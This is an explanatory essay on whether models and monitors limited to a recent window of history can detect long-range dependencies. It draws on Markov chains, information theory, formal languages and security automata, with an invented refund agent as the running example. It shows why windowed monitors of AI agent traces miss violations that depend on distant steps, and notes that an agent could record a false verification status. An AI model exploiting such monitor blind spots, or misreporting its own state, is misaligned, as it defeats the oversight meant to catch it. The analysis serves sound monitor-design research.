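# Whether models with a truncated history can detect long-range dependencies in behaviour

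## What a truncated history is, and what counts as a long-range dependency

A truncated-history model predicts or judges the next step of a sequence using only the most recent steps. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, trace the mathematics back to 1913, when Andrei Markov used 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* to estimate whether the next letter would be a vowel or a consonant, given the one or two letters before it. Engineers later built speech recognisers on the same principle, and biologists used it to describe animal behaviour. The principle matters again for the oversight of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a long series of messages and calls to software tools. A trace is the record of one such run. A monitor is a program or model that reads the trace and raises an alarm, and its operator may give it only the latest part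 to save time and money.

A long-range dependency is, roughly, a case where a step far back determines what should happen now but has left no trace in any step since. Such cases are a problem for a model with a truncated history. The definition needs care because much of what looks like long memory is a short memory applied many times.

### Tables, windows and orders

A model with a truncated history takes in behaviour as a string of symbols from a finite alphabet, which may stand for letters, body postures or kinds of tool call. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treats any such string as the output of a source that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it. If those probabilities depend only on the last k symbols, the source is a Markov chain of order k, and those k symbols are the window.

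The matching model is a table with one row for every possible string of k symbols. Each row holds the probabilities of the next symbol, estimated from counts. In a collection of restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, the word "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the order-1 table gives "to" a probability of 0.66 after "want". Linguists call this an n-gram model, and their n includes the predicted word, so a trigram model has order 2.

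A full transition table of order k for an alphabet of m symbols needs m^k rows, with m − 1 free numbers in each (Berchtold and Raftery, 2002, *The Mixture Transition Distribution Model for High-Order Markov Chains*). With five symbols, a table of order 4 already needs 2,500 free numbers, and at order 900 the number of rows would have 630 digits. Data run out long before that. Berchtold and Raftery filled a table of order 2 from 744 hourly wind readings, coded into four directions, and one of its sixteen rows rested on two observations and another on none. When they compared full tables by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises every parameter, order 1 scored better than orders 2 and 3. A modeller may therefore choose a short window for lack of data, however long the memory of the process is.

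James, Mahoney and colleagues (2018), in *The Many Roads to Synchrony*, give the standard definition of that memory. The Markov order of a process is the smallest ℓ for which

P(next step | last ℓ steps) = P(next step | whole past).

A sequence of independent coin flips has Markov order 0, and some processes have infinite Markov order. A model with window length k can lose information only when k is smaller than the Markov order of the process it models.

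The Markov order does not measure how much a model loses by truncating its history. James and colleagues took a process of order 3 and redrew its transition probabilities several dozen times, keeping the same set of possible transitions, and the order stayed at 3 every time. So a process in which the distant past matters once in a million steps can have the same order as one in which it matters constantly.

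### The refund case

In an invented example, a customer-service agent may issue a refund only if it has verified the customer's identity earlier in the run. Five symbols describe its behaviour: V for identity verification, W for ordinary work, Q for a refund request, R for a refund and D for a refusal. The agent verifies the customer at step 5 in half of all runs, and in the other half it does ordinary work at that step, as it does in the neighbouring steps. The refund request arrives about 900 W steps later.

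| Run | Step 5 | In between | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, customer verified | V | about 900 W | Q | R |
| Normal, customer not verified | W | about 900 W | Q | D |
| Violation | W | about 900 W | Q | R |

In every run, any window shorter than the gap contains only W's and a final Q at the moment of decision. Tables of order 10 and order 500 therefore each have a single row for this moment. In a table trained on normal runs, that row gives R and D a probability of one half each. The Markov order of the process is about 900, and would be the same if the agent verified only one customer in a thousand.

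The figure depends on the choice of alphabet. If an analyst deletes every W before modelling, the strings become V Q R and Q D. A model of order 2 that also marks the start of each run then predicts the outcome perfectly. But the analyst has to know beforehand to delete the W's.

### Bits

Information theory measures how much the past contributes. The entropy of an outcome is the smallest average number of bits that any code can use to report it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four. A code that gives every horse a three-digit binary number uses 3 bits per race. A code that gives the favourites shorter numbers can average 2 bits, which is the entropy.

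Cross-entropy is the average code length when the code is based on a model instead of the true probabilities. Someone who believes that all eight horses have equal chances will use the three-digit code, so the cross-entropy of that belief is 3 bits. This exceeds the entropy by 1 bit, and the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the truth and the model. The textbook chapter *Shannon Entropy and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* proves that cross-entropy is always the sum of the entropy and the KL divergence, and that the divergence is zero only when the model has exactly the right probabilities. For a sequence, the code length is averaged per step.

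Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing another. A fair coin toss takes 1 bit to describe. If a witness reports the toss and is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the report, so the mutual information between the toss and the report is 0.53 bits. Conditional mutual information is the same saving for someone who already knows a third variable.

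With the window as that third variable, these quantities measure the effect of truncation directly. Shannon proved that the entropy of the next symbol, given the last k, never rises as k grows and approaches a floor, the entropy of the source. If no influence reaches back further than k symbols, the value at k equals the floor. Otherwise, the gap between them is the conditional mutual information between the next symbol and everything older than the window, which is also the smallest average KL divergence that any model confined to the window can achieve. For the refund agent's answer to Q, the gap is one bit, because the full history determines an answer that has even odds given the window alone.

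### Models with a window and models with a state

A fixed-order model uses the same number of past steps every time. Berchtold and Raftery review one such model, the mixture transition distribution, which needs fewer parameters than a full table of transition probabilities. It adds up a weighted contribution from each past step, so each extra step of history adds only one parameter. They fitted it to a 204-day record of whether an epileptic patient had a seizure on each day. The best version used the previous eight days and gave the largest weight to the eighth day back. Its BIC was 251.9, only slightly better than the 252.7 for a four-day version, so the evidence for an eight-day memory is weak.

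A variable-order model uses a longer context only where doing so changes the prediction. In *Learning Behaviour Models of Human Activities*, Galata, Johnson and Hogg (1999) tracked the outline of a person exercising on video and matched it at each moment to one of 71 typical shapes. Their procedure compared the predictions from a longer and a shorter context, and kept the longer one if the KL divergence between the two predictions, multiplied by the longer context's frequency, exceeded a threshold. With contexts of up to 19 shapes, the model had 265 states, whereas a full table of order 4 would have had about 25 million rows. It also predicted later movements substantially better than a first-order model did. However, its history is still limited to 19 shapes, and because the divergence is multiplied by frequency, a rare context must change the prediction a great deal to be kept.

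Unlike the models above, a sliding-window detector returns a score instead of a prediction. It scores the last k steps by comparing them with stretches of normal behaviour or passing them to a classifier, then moves forward one step. If the operator adds up the scores over a run, the running total is a stored summary of the past, so the detector and the total together no longer count as a truncated-history model.

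A language model with a limited context also computes its predictions, or its verdict on a trace, from a bounded stretch of text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that an n-gram model cannot apply what it has learned to a new context unless the words are identical, whereas a neural network represents similar words in similar ways. This makes the network far better at using text inside its window, but it still can't use text outside it. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so one long tool result can push dozens of earlier steps out of reach. If the context holds the entire trace, or a running summary of it, the history is not truncated in the sense used here.

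A hidden Markov model instead has an unobserved state that evolves as a first-order chain and determines the probabilities of the visible symbol at each step. For the refund agent, the state must record whether verification has happened and whether a request is pending. V accompanies the change to "verified", the W's leave the state unchanged, and after Q the state determines whether R or D follows. One bit is enough to store the verification status over 900 steps, or over nine million. Shannon described such states as the "residue of influence" of the preceding letters. Although the hidden chain is first-order, James and colleagues note that the Markov order of the visible symbols can be anything from zero to infinity.

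Even if a model has room for the right state, training may not find it. Galata and colleagues preferred variable-order models partly because the usual fitting procedures for large hidden Markov models often get stuck at solutions that no small adjustment improves.

### Correlation at a distance

Imagine a signal light that is either red or green and changes colour with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step. Two readings taken 300 steps apart agree about 77 per cent of the time, and they share 0.23 bits of mutual information. A plot of correlation against distance would show a link stretching over hundreds of steps. Yet this is a first-order chain. Anyone who knows the present colour gains nothing from the reading 300 steps ago when predicting the next one, because the whole link runs through the readings in between. A window of a single step loses nothing here. (How quickly such links fade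 is a question about the chain's transition probabilities.)

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures*, the conditional mutual information between X and Z, given Y, is zero exactly when the three form a chain X → Y → Z, in which X bears on Z only through Y. If X is the older past, Y the window and Z the next step, this rule distinguishes the signal light from the refund agent. Both show correlation at a distance, but only the agent's distant step adds information about the next step once the window is known.

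Dependency can also exist without any correlation between the two steps. Suppose an agent sets one random flag early in a run and another just before a request, and approves the request exactly when the flags differ. The early flag by itself shares no information with the approval. Once the late flag is known, the early flag determines the approval and provides one full bit of information about it. MIT OpenCourseWare uses this construction, the exclusive-or of two fair coins, to show that conditioning can raise mutual information as well as lower it. A search for correlated pairs of steps would miss this dependency. The additive mixture model would miss it too, because no sum of separate contributions from the two flags reproduces an exclusive-or.

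When both flags are older than the window, neither one alone helps predict the next step, even given the window, but the two together do. A safe definition must therefore refer to the older past as a whole. A process has a long-range dependency, relative to a window of k steps, if the mutual information between the next step and everything older than the window, conditional on the window, is above zero. For a process with stable statistics, this means a Markov order greater than k. The definition is statistical, so the numbers would look the same whether verification itself made the refund possible or some unrecorded fact, such as the customer's account type, led the agent both to verify and to refund.

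### Predicting, discovering, catching

Whether a truncated-history model can "detect" a dependency is really three questions, and the refund case answers them differently.

Prediction concerns how much information about each next step, in bits, is lost without the older past. The refund agent's window loses one bit at the step after Q and none throughout the long stretch of W's.

Discovery means establishing from recorded runs that the dependency exists. An analyst with complete traces can sort the runs by whether V occurred and count refunds in each group. In twenty normal runs, the outcome would match the presence or absence of V every time. If the agent decided by coin toss, the chance of all twenty matching would be about one in a million. This calculation assumes the analyst already suspects V. An analyst who has to test every earlier step, and combinations of steps like the two flags,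 faces a much larger search and needs more runs.

Catching a violation means detecting it in a single run, usually while the run is still going on. A refund without verification ends in W, W, Q, R, like half of all normal runs, so a detector limited to those steps cannot flag it without also flagging every legitimate refund. A program that stores a single bit when V occurs and checks it at R catches every case, though it may be useless for predicting anything else the agent does. If the company wrote the refund rule, it already knows which earlier step to store and doesn't have to discover the dependency first.

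## Why a short memory predicts well on average

When the distant past matters, a model that sees only a recent window of history loses some information, but the average number of bits it loses has a limit that does not depend on how far back the relevant events are. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved this for any random process whose past and future share a finite amount of information. The theorem helps explain why tables of short contexts worked so well in speech recognition and machine translation. It also shows how a model can have an excellent prediction score while treating a forbidden refund exactly like a permitted one.

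### The bound and its proof

Let I stand for the mutual information, in bits, between everything before a given step and everything from that step onwards, averaged over all steps. The best model of order k gives each possible next symbol its true probability given the last k symbols. An ideal predictor would use the true probabilities given the entire past. Sharan and colleagues showed that the KL divergence between the two predictions, averaged over steps, is at most

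I / k bits.

The formula does not include the size of the alphabet or the length of the dependencies. The statistics of the process may even change over time.

The proof rests on the chain rule of mutual information. What the past reveals about a series of steps is what it reveals about the first step, plus what it reveals about the second to someone who has already seen the first, and so on. Write x1, …, xk for the next k steps. Then

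I(past; x1 … xk) = I(past; x1) + I(past; x2 | x1) + … + I(past; xk | x1 … xk−1).

On average the left side cannot exceed I, because these k steps are only part of the future. Each term on the right is the loss of a predictor whose record starts at x1. A predictor with a k-step window loses no more than that at any of these steps. When it predicts x3, for instance, its window holds x1, x2 and the k − 2 steps before them. Over the k steps it therefore loses at most I bits in total, or I/k per step. Repeating the argument for each block of k steps in a long sequence gives the long-run average.

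A second derivation of the same bound applies to processes with stable statistics. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* measures how much more random the process looks at each window length than it really is, and adds up these overestimates. The sum is the excess entropy, which *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) describes as "the cost of amnesia". By the chain rule it equals I, so the losses at all window lengths add up to exactly I bits. Since a longer window never loses more than a shorter one, the loss at length k cannot exceed I/k.

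### How surprises reveal the past

Sharan and colleagues also give an intuition for the result. If a prediction is bad, the symbol that arrives must carry information about the older past, since knowing the older past would have improved the prediction. That symbol is now inside the window, where later predictions can use it. The past holds only I bits of information about the future, so the number of bad predictions is limited.

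One of their illustrations is a process that endlessly repeats a fixed 1,024-bit string containing every possible ten-bit pattern exactly once per cycle (a de Bruijn sequence). An observer knows the string but not the position at which the recording starts. The observer has only an even chance of guessing the first bit, but seeing it rules out half of the 1,024 positions. The second bit rules out half of the remaining 512. After ten bits only one position is left, and from then on the observer predicts every bit correctly.

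Correlations in this process never fade, since bits 1,024 steps apart always agree. Yet a window of ten steps predicts the next bit as well as the full history does. Any shorter window loses a full bit at each step, because each nine-bit pattern occurs twice per cycle, followed once by 0 and once by 1. The losses for window lengths 0 to 9 add up to 10 bits, which is exactly the information that past and future share.

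A separate proof makes this intuition precise for hidden Markov models. It tracks the odds that an observer would assign to the true hidden state at the start of the window. At each step, the logarithm of these odds rises on average by at least half the squared error of the window's prediction, measured against a predictor that was told the starting state. Large errors cannot continue for long, because the observer would soon identify the state. This version of the result holds for nearly every starting state, but it is still an average over the steps inside the window.

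### A slow process with 1,024 states

In a hidden Markov model, the past affects the future only through the current hidden state. If there are 1,024 states, the current one carries at most log2 1,024 = 10 bits of information, so I is at most 10. A window of 100 steps then loses at most 0.1 bit per step, and a window of 1,000 steps at most 0.01. These bounds hold however slowly the process mixes, that is, however long its starting state continues to affect it. They hold even for the repeating string, where that effect never fades.

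*Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) derives the same limit and cites a similar one from Birch (1962). It also extends the argument to renewal processes, in which the waiting times between events are random and independent. In its example, an insurer predicts whether a driver will have an accident tomorrow. The time since the last accident may matter however long it is, so the Markov order can be infinite, and there may be no finite number of hidden states that is enough. But a record of n days can contain at most about log2 n bits of information about the wait that was under way when the record began. For 1,000 days that is about 10 bits, which again gives an average loss of at most about 0.01 bit per day.

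Predictions with a loss of 0.1 bit can still be wrong by up to 19 percentage points on average. This limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to bound differences in probability. For example, a forecaster who says 50 per cent when the true probability is 69 per cent loses about 0.1 bit.

The value of I can be much smaller than the memory a perfect predictor needs. Sharan and colleagues cite a result by Harsha and others on pairs of variables in which any complete summary of what one reveals about the other is exponentially longer than the information they share. A small I therefore guarantees that a window does well on average, but not that some equally small state would predict perfectly.

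### The price in data

The bound applies to a model that already has the true probabilities for every window. In practice, a model has to estimate them, and with five symbols and a window of 100 steps, the full table has about 8 × 10^69 rows. A hidden Markov model with 1,024 states and the same five symbols has only about a million free parameters.

Sharan and colleagues prove that a modeller can predict by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current window, if the data come from a hidden Markov model and the sequence is long enough. With m symbols, the sequence must have at least m^(ck) steps, for some constant c. Their guarantee covers differences in probability but not KL divergence, which becomes infinite because a counting table gives probability zero to a symbol it has not yet seen. Without the assumption of a hidden Markov model, a single sequence of any length may not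 be enough, because the process may behave differently at different times. The modeller then needs on the order of m^(k+1) separate runs.

These are worst-case figures. The repeating string contains only 1,024 different windows of any length from ten upwards, so one or two cycles fill the table. The refund agent also produces few distinct windows, because most of them consist entirely of W's. (There are also ways to estimate long contexts from less data when the process has a suitable structure.)

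In general, even a cleverer method cannot get the same accuracy from a shorter window, and this result needs no unproven assumption. The paper describes a process that emits random bits, repeats the first few, and then starts again. If it emits 990 random bits and repeats the first ten, any predictor with a window of 989 steps or fewer can only guess at the repeated bits, even if it knows its position in the cycle. It therefore loses 10 bits in every 1,000 steps, or 0.01 bit per step. Past and future share 9.9 bits on average, and dividing that by the window length of 989 gives a bound of 0.01001, which is almost exactly the actual loss. More generally, the paper proves that some hidden Markov models with N states require a window proportional to log N divided by the acceptable loss.

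### Could a faster learner need less data?

In principle, a learner could manage with far less data than the full table requires. Sharan and colleagues note that, for a given accuracy, on the order of N² + Nm observations contain enough information to predict well from a hidden Markov model with N states. Computing the prediction in a reasonable time is the hard part, though their two hardness results both rest on unproven assumptions.

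For large alphabets, a conjecture by Feldman and colleagues implies that any learner whose running time is polynomial in the alphabet size needs about as much data as the table, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The argument uses a process in which every letter has a hidden value of 0 or 1. The process emits a block of random letters and then several check bits, each of which records whether the hidden values of certain letters add up to an odd or an even number. Occasionally, the process replaces the check bits with random bits. A learner that predicts the check bits well can also distinguish a random list of logical constraints from a list with a planted solution. The conjecture is that every polynomial-time algorithm needs a very long list to do this. Researchers have proved it only for two broad families of algorithms, one that works only from estimated averages and one based on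 semidefinite programming.

The other result needs only two symbols and rests on the problem of learning parity with noise. A learner sees strings of random bits, each with an extra bit that gives the parity, odd or even, of the bits in a secret subset of positions. A small fraction of these parity bits are wrong. Linear algebra would find the subset if there were no errors, but with them the fastest algorithm the paper cites takes about 2^(n/log n) time and samples for strings of n bits. If no algorithm is much faster, then predicting some hidden Markov models to within a small loss e takes time or data that grow almost exponentially in (log N)/e.

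Han and colleagues show that the best possible loss depends heavily on the number of hidden states. When the numbers of states (N) and symbols (m) are small and fixed, this loss is proportional to (log T)/T after T observations. The earlier guarantee, from approximating the process by a window, was proportional to 1/log T. At a million observations the two formulas differ by a factor of about 5,000, ignoring constants. Their better method averages over all possible sequences of hidden states. It runs in time polynomial in T, but the exponent grows with N² + Nm, so the method is too slow for 1,024 states.

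For larger models, the efficient method again uses a window, with a length proportional to log T. With two symbols, its loss is of order (log N)/(log T). Under a specific noisy-parity assumption, no efficient method can improve on that by more than a factor of about log log T once N somewhat exceeds log T. The case where N grows as a power of T is left open.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to real behaviour. The hard cases all depend on parities, where changing a single bit reverses the answer. Sharan and colleagues suggest that processes which remain predictable when some observations are corrupted might need much less data, but they do not prove it. An agent's habits may well be like this. A rule that depends on one early step is not, because the prediction fails if that step is lost from the record.

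### One step in nine hundred

The refund agent resembles the process with repeated bits, with a single bit set early and used late. During the long wait, the past and the future share about one bit, which is whether the agent has verified the customer. By the theorem, a window of 500 steps therefore loses at most about 1/500, or 0.002 bits per step. The actual loss is one bit in a run of just over 900 steps, or about 0.001 bits per step.

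| | Window of 500 steps | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per step | about 0.001 bit | 0 |
| Loss at the step after Q | 1 bit | 0 |
| Probability of R after Q, customer verified | 1/2 | 1 |
| Probability of R after Q, customer not verified | 1/2 | 0 |
| AUROC for violations against legitimate refunds | 0.5 | 1 |

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case higher than a random good one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a monitor scores each refund by how improbable it was under the window model. Good and bad refunds have identical windows, so they get the same score, every comparison is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. No other way of scoring the window can do better.

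A detector's score depends on which good cases it is tested against. A detector that flags every refund and no refusal has an AUROC of 0.75 against all normal runs, because half of those runs end in a refusal. That would look like partial success, even though the detector can't tell a forbidden refund from a permitted one.

Real work is also more varied than a string of W's. If each ordinary step took 1.5 bits to describe, a run would take about 1,350 bits with the whole history and one bit more with the window. A developer who compared the two models by cross-entropy would see a difference of less than 0.1 per cent and might reasonably choose the one that needs less compute.

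A rarer dependency shrinks the difference further, but the violation is no easier to catch. If the agent verified one customer in a thousand, the window model would do only about 0.011 bit worse at the moment of decision. It would give refunds a low probability, but the same probability whether they were legitimate or forbidden, so the AUROC would still be 0.5.

The theorem limits how often a window can fail badly. If I is 10 bits and the window has 1,000 steps, at most one step in fifty can have an expected loss of half a bit or more. In a long run that is still many steps, and because the theorem bounds only the total loss, they could be the steps that matter most, such as refunds, deletions or payments.

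Sharan and colleagues met the same problem when constructing their hard cases. If they had put only a single check bit at the end of each block, a predictor that guessed that bit would have been nearly optimal on average, because all the bits before it were random. They had to add more check bits before not knowing the secret noticeably raised the average error.

### Measures that count the important steps

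The authors regard average error as meaningful, and the theorem as good news, for tasks such as financial forecasting or reading printed characters. For tasks that depend on long-range structure, such as following a narrative, they call the theorem "a kind of negative result", since models that ignore such structure can still score well. On these tasks, a low average error is poor evidence that a model has learned the structure.

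One suggested alternative is to reward correct predictions more when the symbol is uncommon. This would help in the refund case. If each of the five symbols counted equally, however often it occurred, the window's extra loss would rise from 0.001 bit to 0.4 bit, because the extra loss is a full bit on R and on D and almost nothing on the other three. But this helps only if the refund has its own symbol. If the trace recorded both refunds and routine database queries as "tool call", weighting by rarity would hardly change the score.

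The authors suspect that their proof might extend to reweighted measures, and a simple case is easy to see. If no step counts more than ten times the average step, the weighted loss is at most ten times I/k, which still shrinks as the window grows. To expose a dependency that matters at one step in 900, a measure has to weight that step hundreds of times more than the others.

Measuring accuracy instead of bits does not solve the problem either. Jiang (2026), in *Memory Prediction Excess*, measures how much the past raises the chance of guessing the next symbol correctly, compared with always guessing the most common one. A version for limited histories measures the gain from the last k steps alone. After Q, the whole history raises the chance of predicting the refund agent correctly from one half to certainty. But the measure averages over all possible histories before a given step, so if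 the request can arrive at any of 900 steps, the distant past adds only about 0.0006 at each step. Accuracy can also miss a dependency entirely. If verified customers received refunds 90 per cent of the time and unverified ones 60 per cent, the best guess would be "refund" for both, and the distant past would add nothing to the score. Jiang also defines the shortest history that achieves the full gain. In the original refund case this would be about 900 steps, but like the Markov order, it does not measure how much the dependency matters.

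Sharan and colleagues also propose evaluating a model only at chosen steps. In language, this means asking questions about a text instead of scoring every word. For the refund agent, it means scoring only the answers to refund requests, where a model limited to the window loses the maximum of one bit every time. But the evaluator has to know beforehand which steps to choose.

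## Which patterns no window can recognise

Scoring the right steps shows that the refund agent's bit is missing but does not supply it. When the deciding fact lies outside the window, every monitor limited to that window will misjudge some cases. This has a short proof, and formal language theory and the theory of security monitors use similar arguments to classify rules by what a monitor must store to check them.

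### Two histories with the same ending

Suppose two histories end in the same k steps, and a rule permits a particular next step after one history but forbids it after the other. A deterministic monitor with a window of k steps receives the same input in both cases and gives the same output, so it either flags the permitted step or misses the forbidden one. Randomness doesn't help, because a monitor that raises the alarm with probability p has a false-alarm rate of p and a miss rate of 1 − p on this pair, and the two always add up to one. The argument doesn't depend on how the monitor computes its output, so it applies equally to a table of counts and to a large language model.

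In the refund case, the verified and unverified histories look identical whenever the gap is at least as long as the window. A long enough window can cover any particular gap, but no single window covers every gap. Lengthening the window from 500 steps to 1,000 would catch violations after a gap of 900 steps but still miss those after 1,100. A monitor that stores one bit at V and checks it at R catches violations after any gap.

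The argument holds only if the two windows are identical. If the agent remarks at step 890 that it has already verified the customer, the two histories differ inside the window. A designer can arrange this by having the refund software store the customer's verification status and attach it to every tool call in the trace, so that a window of one step is enough. If the agent writes the status instead, it could record a false one, by mistake or dishonestly, and nothing in the window would contradict it.

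Linguists use the same reasoning about the sounds of words. Rogers, in *Cognitive Complexity of Linguistic Patterns*, considers the rule that every word must have a syllable that carries the main stress. Take one long word with the stress on its first syllable and another with the stress on its last. A word that begins like the second and ends like the first has no stressed syllable, but each short stretch of it also occurs in one of the original two. A checker that inspects only short stretches and accepts those two words must therefore accept this one as well. In the same way, joining the beginning of a permitted unverified run of the refund agent to the end of a permitted verified run produces the forbidden refund.

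### Rules sorted by the memory they need

Formal language theory treats a rule as the set of strings it permits. Jäger and Rogers (2012), in *Formal language theory*, review a hierarchy of these sets for its relevance to cognitive science, where it helps researchers compare how demanding different patterns are.

A rule is strictly k-local if a string obeys it exactly when every stretch of k consecutive symbols is on a list of permitted stretches. (Marks for the start and end of the string count as symbols.) "A refund must come directly after a refund request" is strictly 2-local. These are the rules a sliding window can check, since the monitor only has to compare each window with the list.

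Rules about distant events can also be strictly local if they have a deadline. If the company accepted a verification only within the 50 steps before the refund, each forbidden stretch would be 50 steps without a V, followed by an R, and a window of 51 steps would be long enough to detect every one. A company that can let verifications expire can therefore make its rule fit a window, though it would have to verify some customers twice.

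A locally testable rule depends on which stretches of k symbols occur anywhere in the string. An example is "a run that contains a deployment must also contain a test directly followed by a sign-off", where k is 2. A monitor can check this rule by sliding a two-step window along the run and recording each pair that occurs. It keeps this record as the window moves on, so it has a state even though it looks at only two steps at a time.

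Piecewise testable rules depend on which subsequences, up to some length, a run contains. A subsequence is a set of symbols that occur in a given order, with any number of other symbols between them. One such rule is that a run containing a deployment must also contain a request and, at any later point, an approval. The list of short stretches cannot show whether a run obeys this rule, because if long stretches of routine work surround both events, swapping the request and the approval leaves the list unchanged.

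If every run ends with its first refund, "a run that contains R must contain V" fully expresses the refund rule, and it is both locally and piecewise testable. But suppose the agent may issue several refunds, all of which must come after the first verification. The run V R V R … obeys this rule, while R V R V … breaks it at the first step. Yet if each pair occurs n times, both runs contain every subsequence of V's and R's up to length n. An auditor who receives only the set of these subsequences at the end of the run therefore cannot tell the two apart. A monitor can do so with a simple test, by checking at each R whether V has already occurred.

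All the rules so far are regular, meaning that a machine with a finite number of states can check them. Rogers, in *Cognitive Complexity in the Sub-Regular Realm*, defines regular rules as those for which the amount of information a checker needs is limited, however long the string is. He contrasts two rules about consonants. Yawelmani Yokuts, a language of California, does not allow three in a row, which a window of three sounds can enforce. A rule against runs of odd length is also regular, but no window can enforce it, because a run may be longer than any window.

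When one command switches a software agent's mode on and off, the current mode depends on whether the command has been used an odd or even number of times. Suppose an agent must not issue refunds in test mode, and the command T toggles that mode. The monitor needs to store only the parity of the number of T's so far. This rule falls outside the star-free languages, a large subclass of the regular languages. Lambert and colleagues attribute to Schützenberger (1965) the result that the star-free languages are those whose automata are aperiodic, meaning that repeating the same input eventually stops changing the state. The toggle's automaton is not aperiodic, because each further T changes the mode again.

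Counting up to a fixed limit also needs only a finite number of states. The rule "refunds must never outnumber approvals" is not regular, because checking it requires counting without a limit, which would take infinitely many states.

| Rule | Window of fixed length | Set of events that have occurred | Sufficient memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund must come directly after a request | Yes | No | One bit |
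| No refund before verification | No | Yes | One bit |
| No message after reading a confidential file | No | Yes | One bit |
| No more than three refunds in a run | No | No | Two bits |
| No refund in test mode, which T toggles | No | No | One bit |
| Refunds never outnumber approvals | No | No | A counter without an upper limit |

If a rule is written as a finite automaton, an algorithm can determine whether any fixed window is enough to recognise it. *On the Structure of Sets Testable in the Strict Sense* (Lambert, 2025) gives algorithms that decide whether a regular rule is strictly local or strictly piecewise, meaning that it only forbids certain subsequences. The ban on messages after reading a file is strictly piecewise. The running time of the test for strictly local rules grows with the fifth power of the input size, while that of the test for strictly piecewise rules grows linearly.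 The input is the rule's algebraic structure, which can be much larger than the automaton, but this hardly matters for rules with two or three states.

### What a security monitor has to store

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses computer security mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has access only to the steps that the current execution has taken so far. It can therefore enforce a rule only if whether an execution breaks the rule depends on that execution alone, no later step can make up for a violation, and every violation shows after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happen.

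The refund rule is a safety property, but a guarantee that every user will eventually get access to a resource is not, because access may still come however long a user has waited. Adding a maximum waiting time makes the guarantee a safety property. A ban on information flow between two variables is also not a safety property, because whether one variable reveals another depends partly on the values they would take in other executions, which the monitor doesn't observe.

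Schneider describes the enforceable rules by security automata, which change state as they read a program's steps and reject the execution at any step for which the current state has no transition. His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has one state for "no file read" and another for "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. The refund monitor also has two states, but its early event permits a later action instead of forbidding one. Several such monitors can run side by side and enforce all their rules, so an operator can add one bit of state for each new rule without redesigning the rest.

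Schneider's definition allows infinitely many states, enough to store the entire history. It marks the limit of what monitoring can achieve but does not show how much is possible with less memory. Basin and colleagues (2012) include history-based access control among the rules within that limit, and a smaller memory is often enough for rules of this kind.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) classifies monitors by the information they keep. A shallow-history automaton stores the set of events it has already allowed, but not their order or how often each occurred. This is enough to enforce the Chinese Wall policy, a well-known rule from consulting. An adviser who has opened one bank's files may not open those of a competing bank, but may open an oil company's. The monitor only has to look up which files the adviser has opened, however long ago that was.

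Fong shows that several other established policies fit the same design. One sorts programs into types by what they do, so once a program has opened a network connection, it counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. Under another, a process that has read untrustworthy data may no longer write to more trustworthy files. In each case an early event restricts what the program may do from then on, and the order of events in between doesn't matter.

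Fong shows the limit of these automata with a rule that permits only the sequences abcd and badc, and their beginnings. After ab the next event must be c, and after ba it must be d. A shallow-history automaton stores the same set, {a, b}, in both cases, so if it allows both permitted sequences, it must also allow abdc. A two-step window can enforce this rule because it shows the order of the last two events, but it can't enforce the refund rule, which the set can. Neither a set of all past events nor a window of recent ones can therefore replace the other.

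The proof uses the indistinguishability argument again, with a stored summary in place of the window. Fong's general framework covers any summary that the monitor can update from the summary's old value and the new event, such as the last k steps or a set of past events. If two histories have the same summary, they will still have the same summary after any identical continuation, so the monitor can never recover the information that separated them.

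Stack inspection, which the Java Virtual Machine uses, is a third example. It bases permissions on the subprograms that are currently running. When a subprogram finishes, its entry disappears from the stack, and the monitor can no longer enforce a rule such as "no `b` once `a` has occurred". A program that called `a` long ago has the same stack as one that never called it. The stack drops events when they finish, rather than when they become old as a window does, but the limitation is much the same.

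Forgetting can also help a monitor. Suppose a document must go through several procedures in a fixed order and may repeat the cycle. Once every procedure has occurred, a monitor that stores only the set of past procedures cannot tell which came last. Fong's forgetful automata can erase all earlier procedures when a new one begins, so the set contains only the latest. But no scheme for erasing events covers every enforceable rule. Two kinds of event can form eight sequences of length three but only four sets, so at least two sequences must produce the same set. No such monitor can therefore enforce a rule that prescribes something different after each of the eight sequences.

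These results depend on what counts as an event. Fong notes that if each event includes its position in the sequence, a set of events contains the full history, so a monitor that stores the set can enforce whatever Schneider's automata can. The time stamps in many traces would work the same way. But the set then grows with every step, so it no longer saves memory.

Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi later studied monitors with limited memory as bounded-history automata, which store histories up to a maximum length. What such a monitor can enforce depends heavily on which events it keeps. If it always keeps the latest k events, it is a sliding window and can enforce only strictly local rules. If it can select events by what they are, one place reserved for V is enough to enforce the refund rule. In either case, a finite alphabet gives only finitely many histories up to the maximum length, so the rules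 the monitor can enforce are regular.

### The even process

A model with a truncated history may still have very little difficulty in practice with a rule that no window can recognise. The standard example is the even process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. It has two hidden states, A and B. In A, the process emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, staying in A after a 0 and moving to B after a 1. In B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A.

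If the window contains a 0, an observer can work out the state by counting the 1s since the last 0. After 0111, for example, the next symbol must be 1. A window of only 1s doesn't determine the state, because it doesn't show where the block began. Blocks can be arbitrarily long, so there are ambiguous windows of every length, and the Markov order is infinite.

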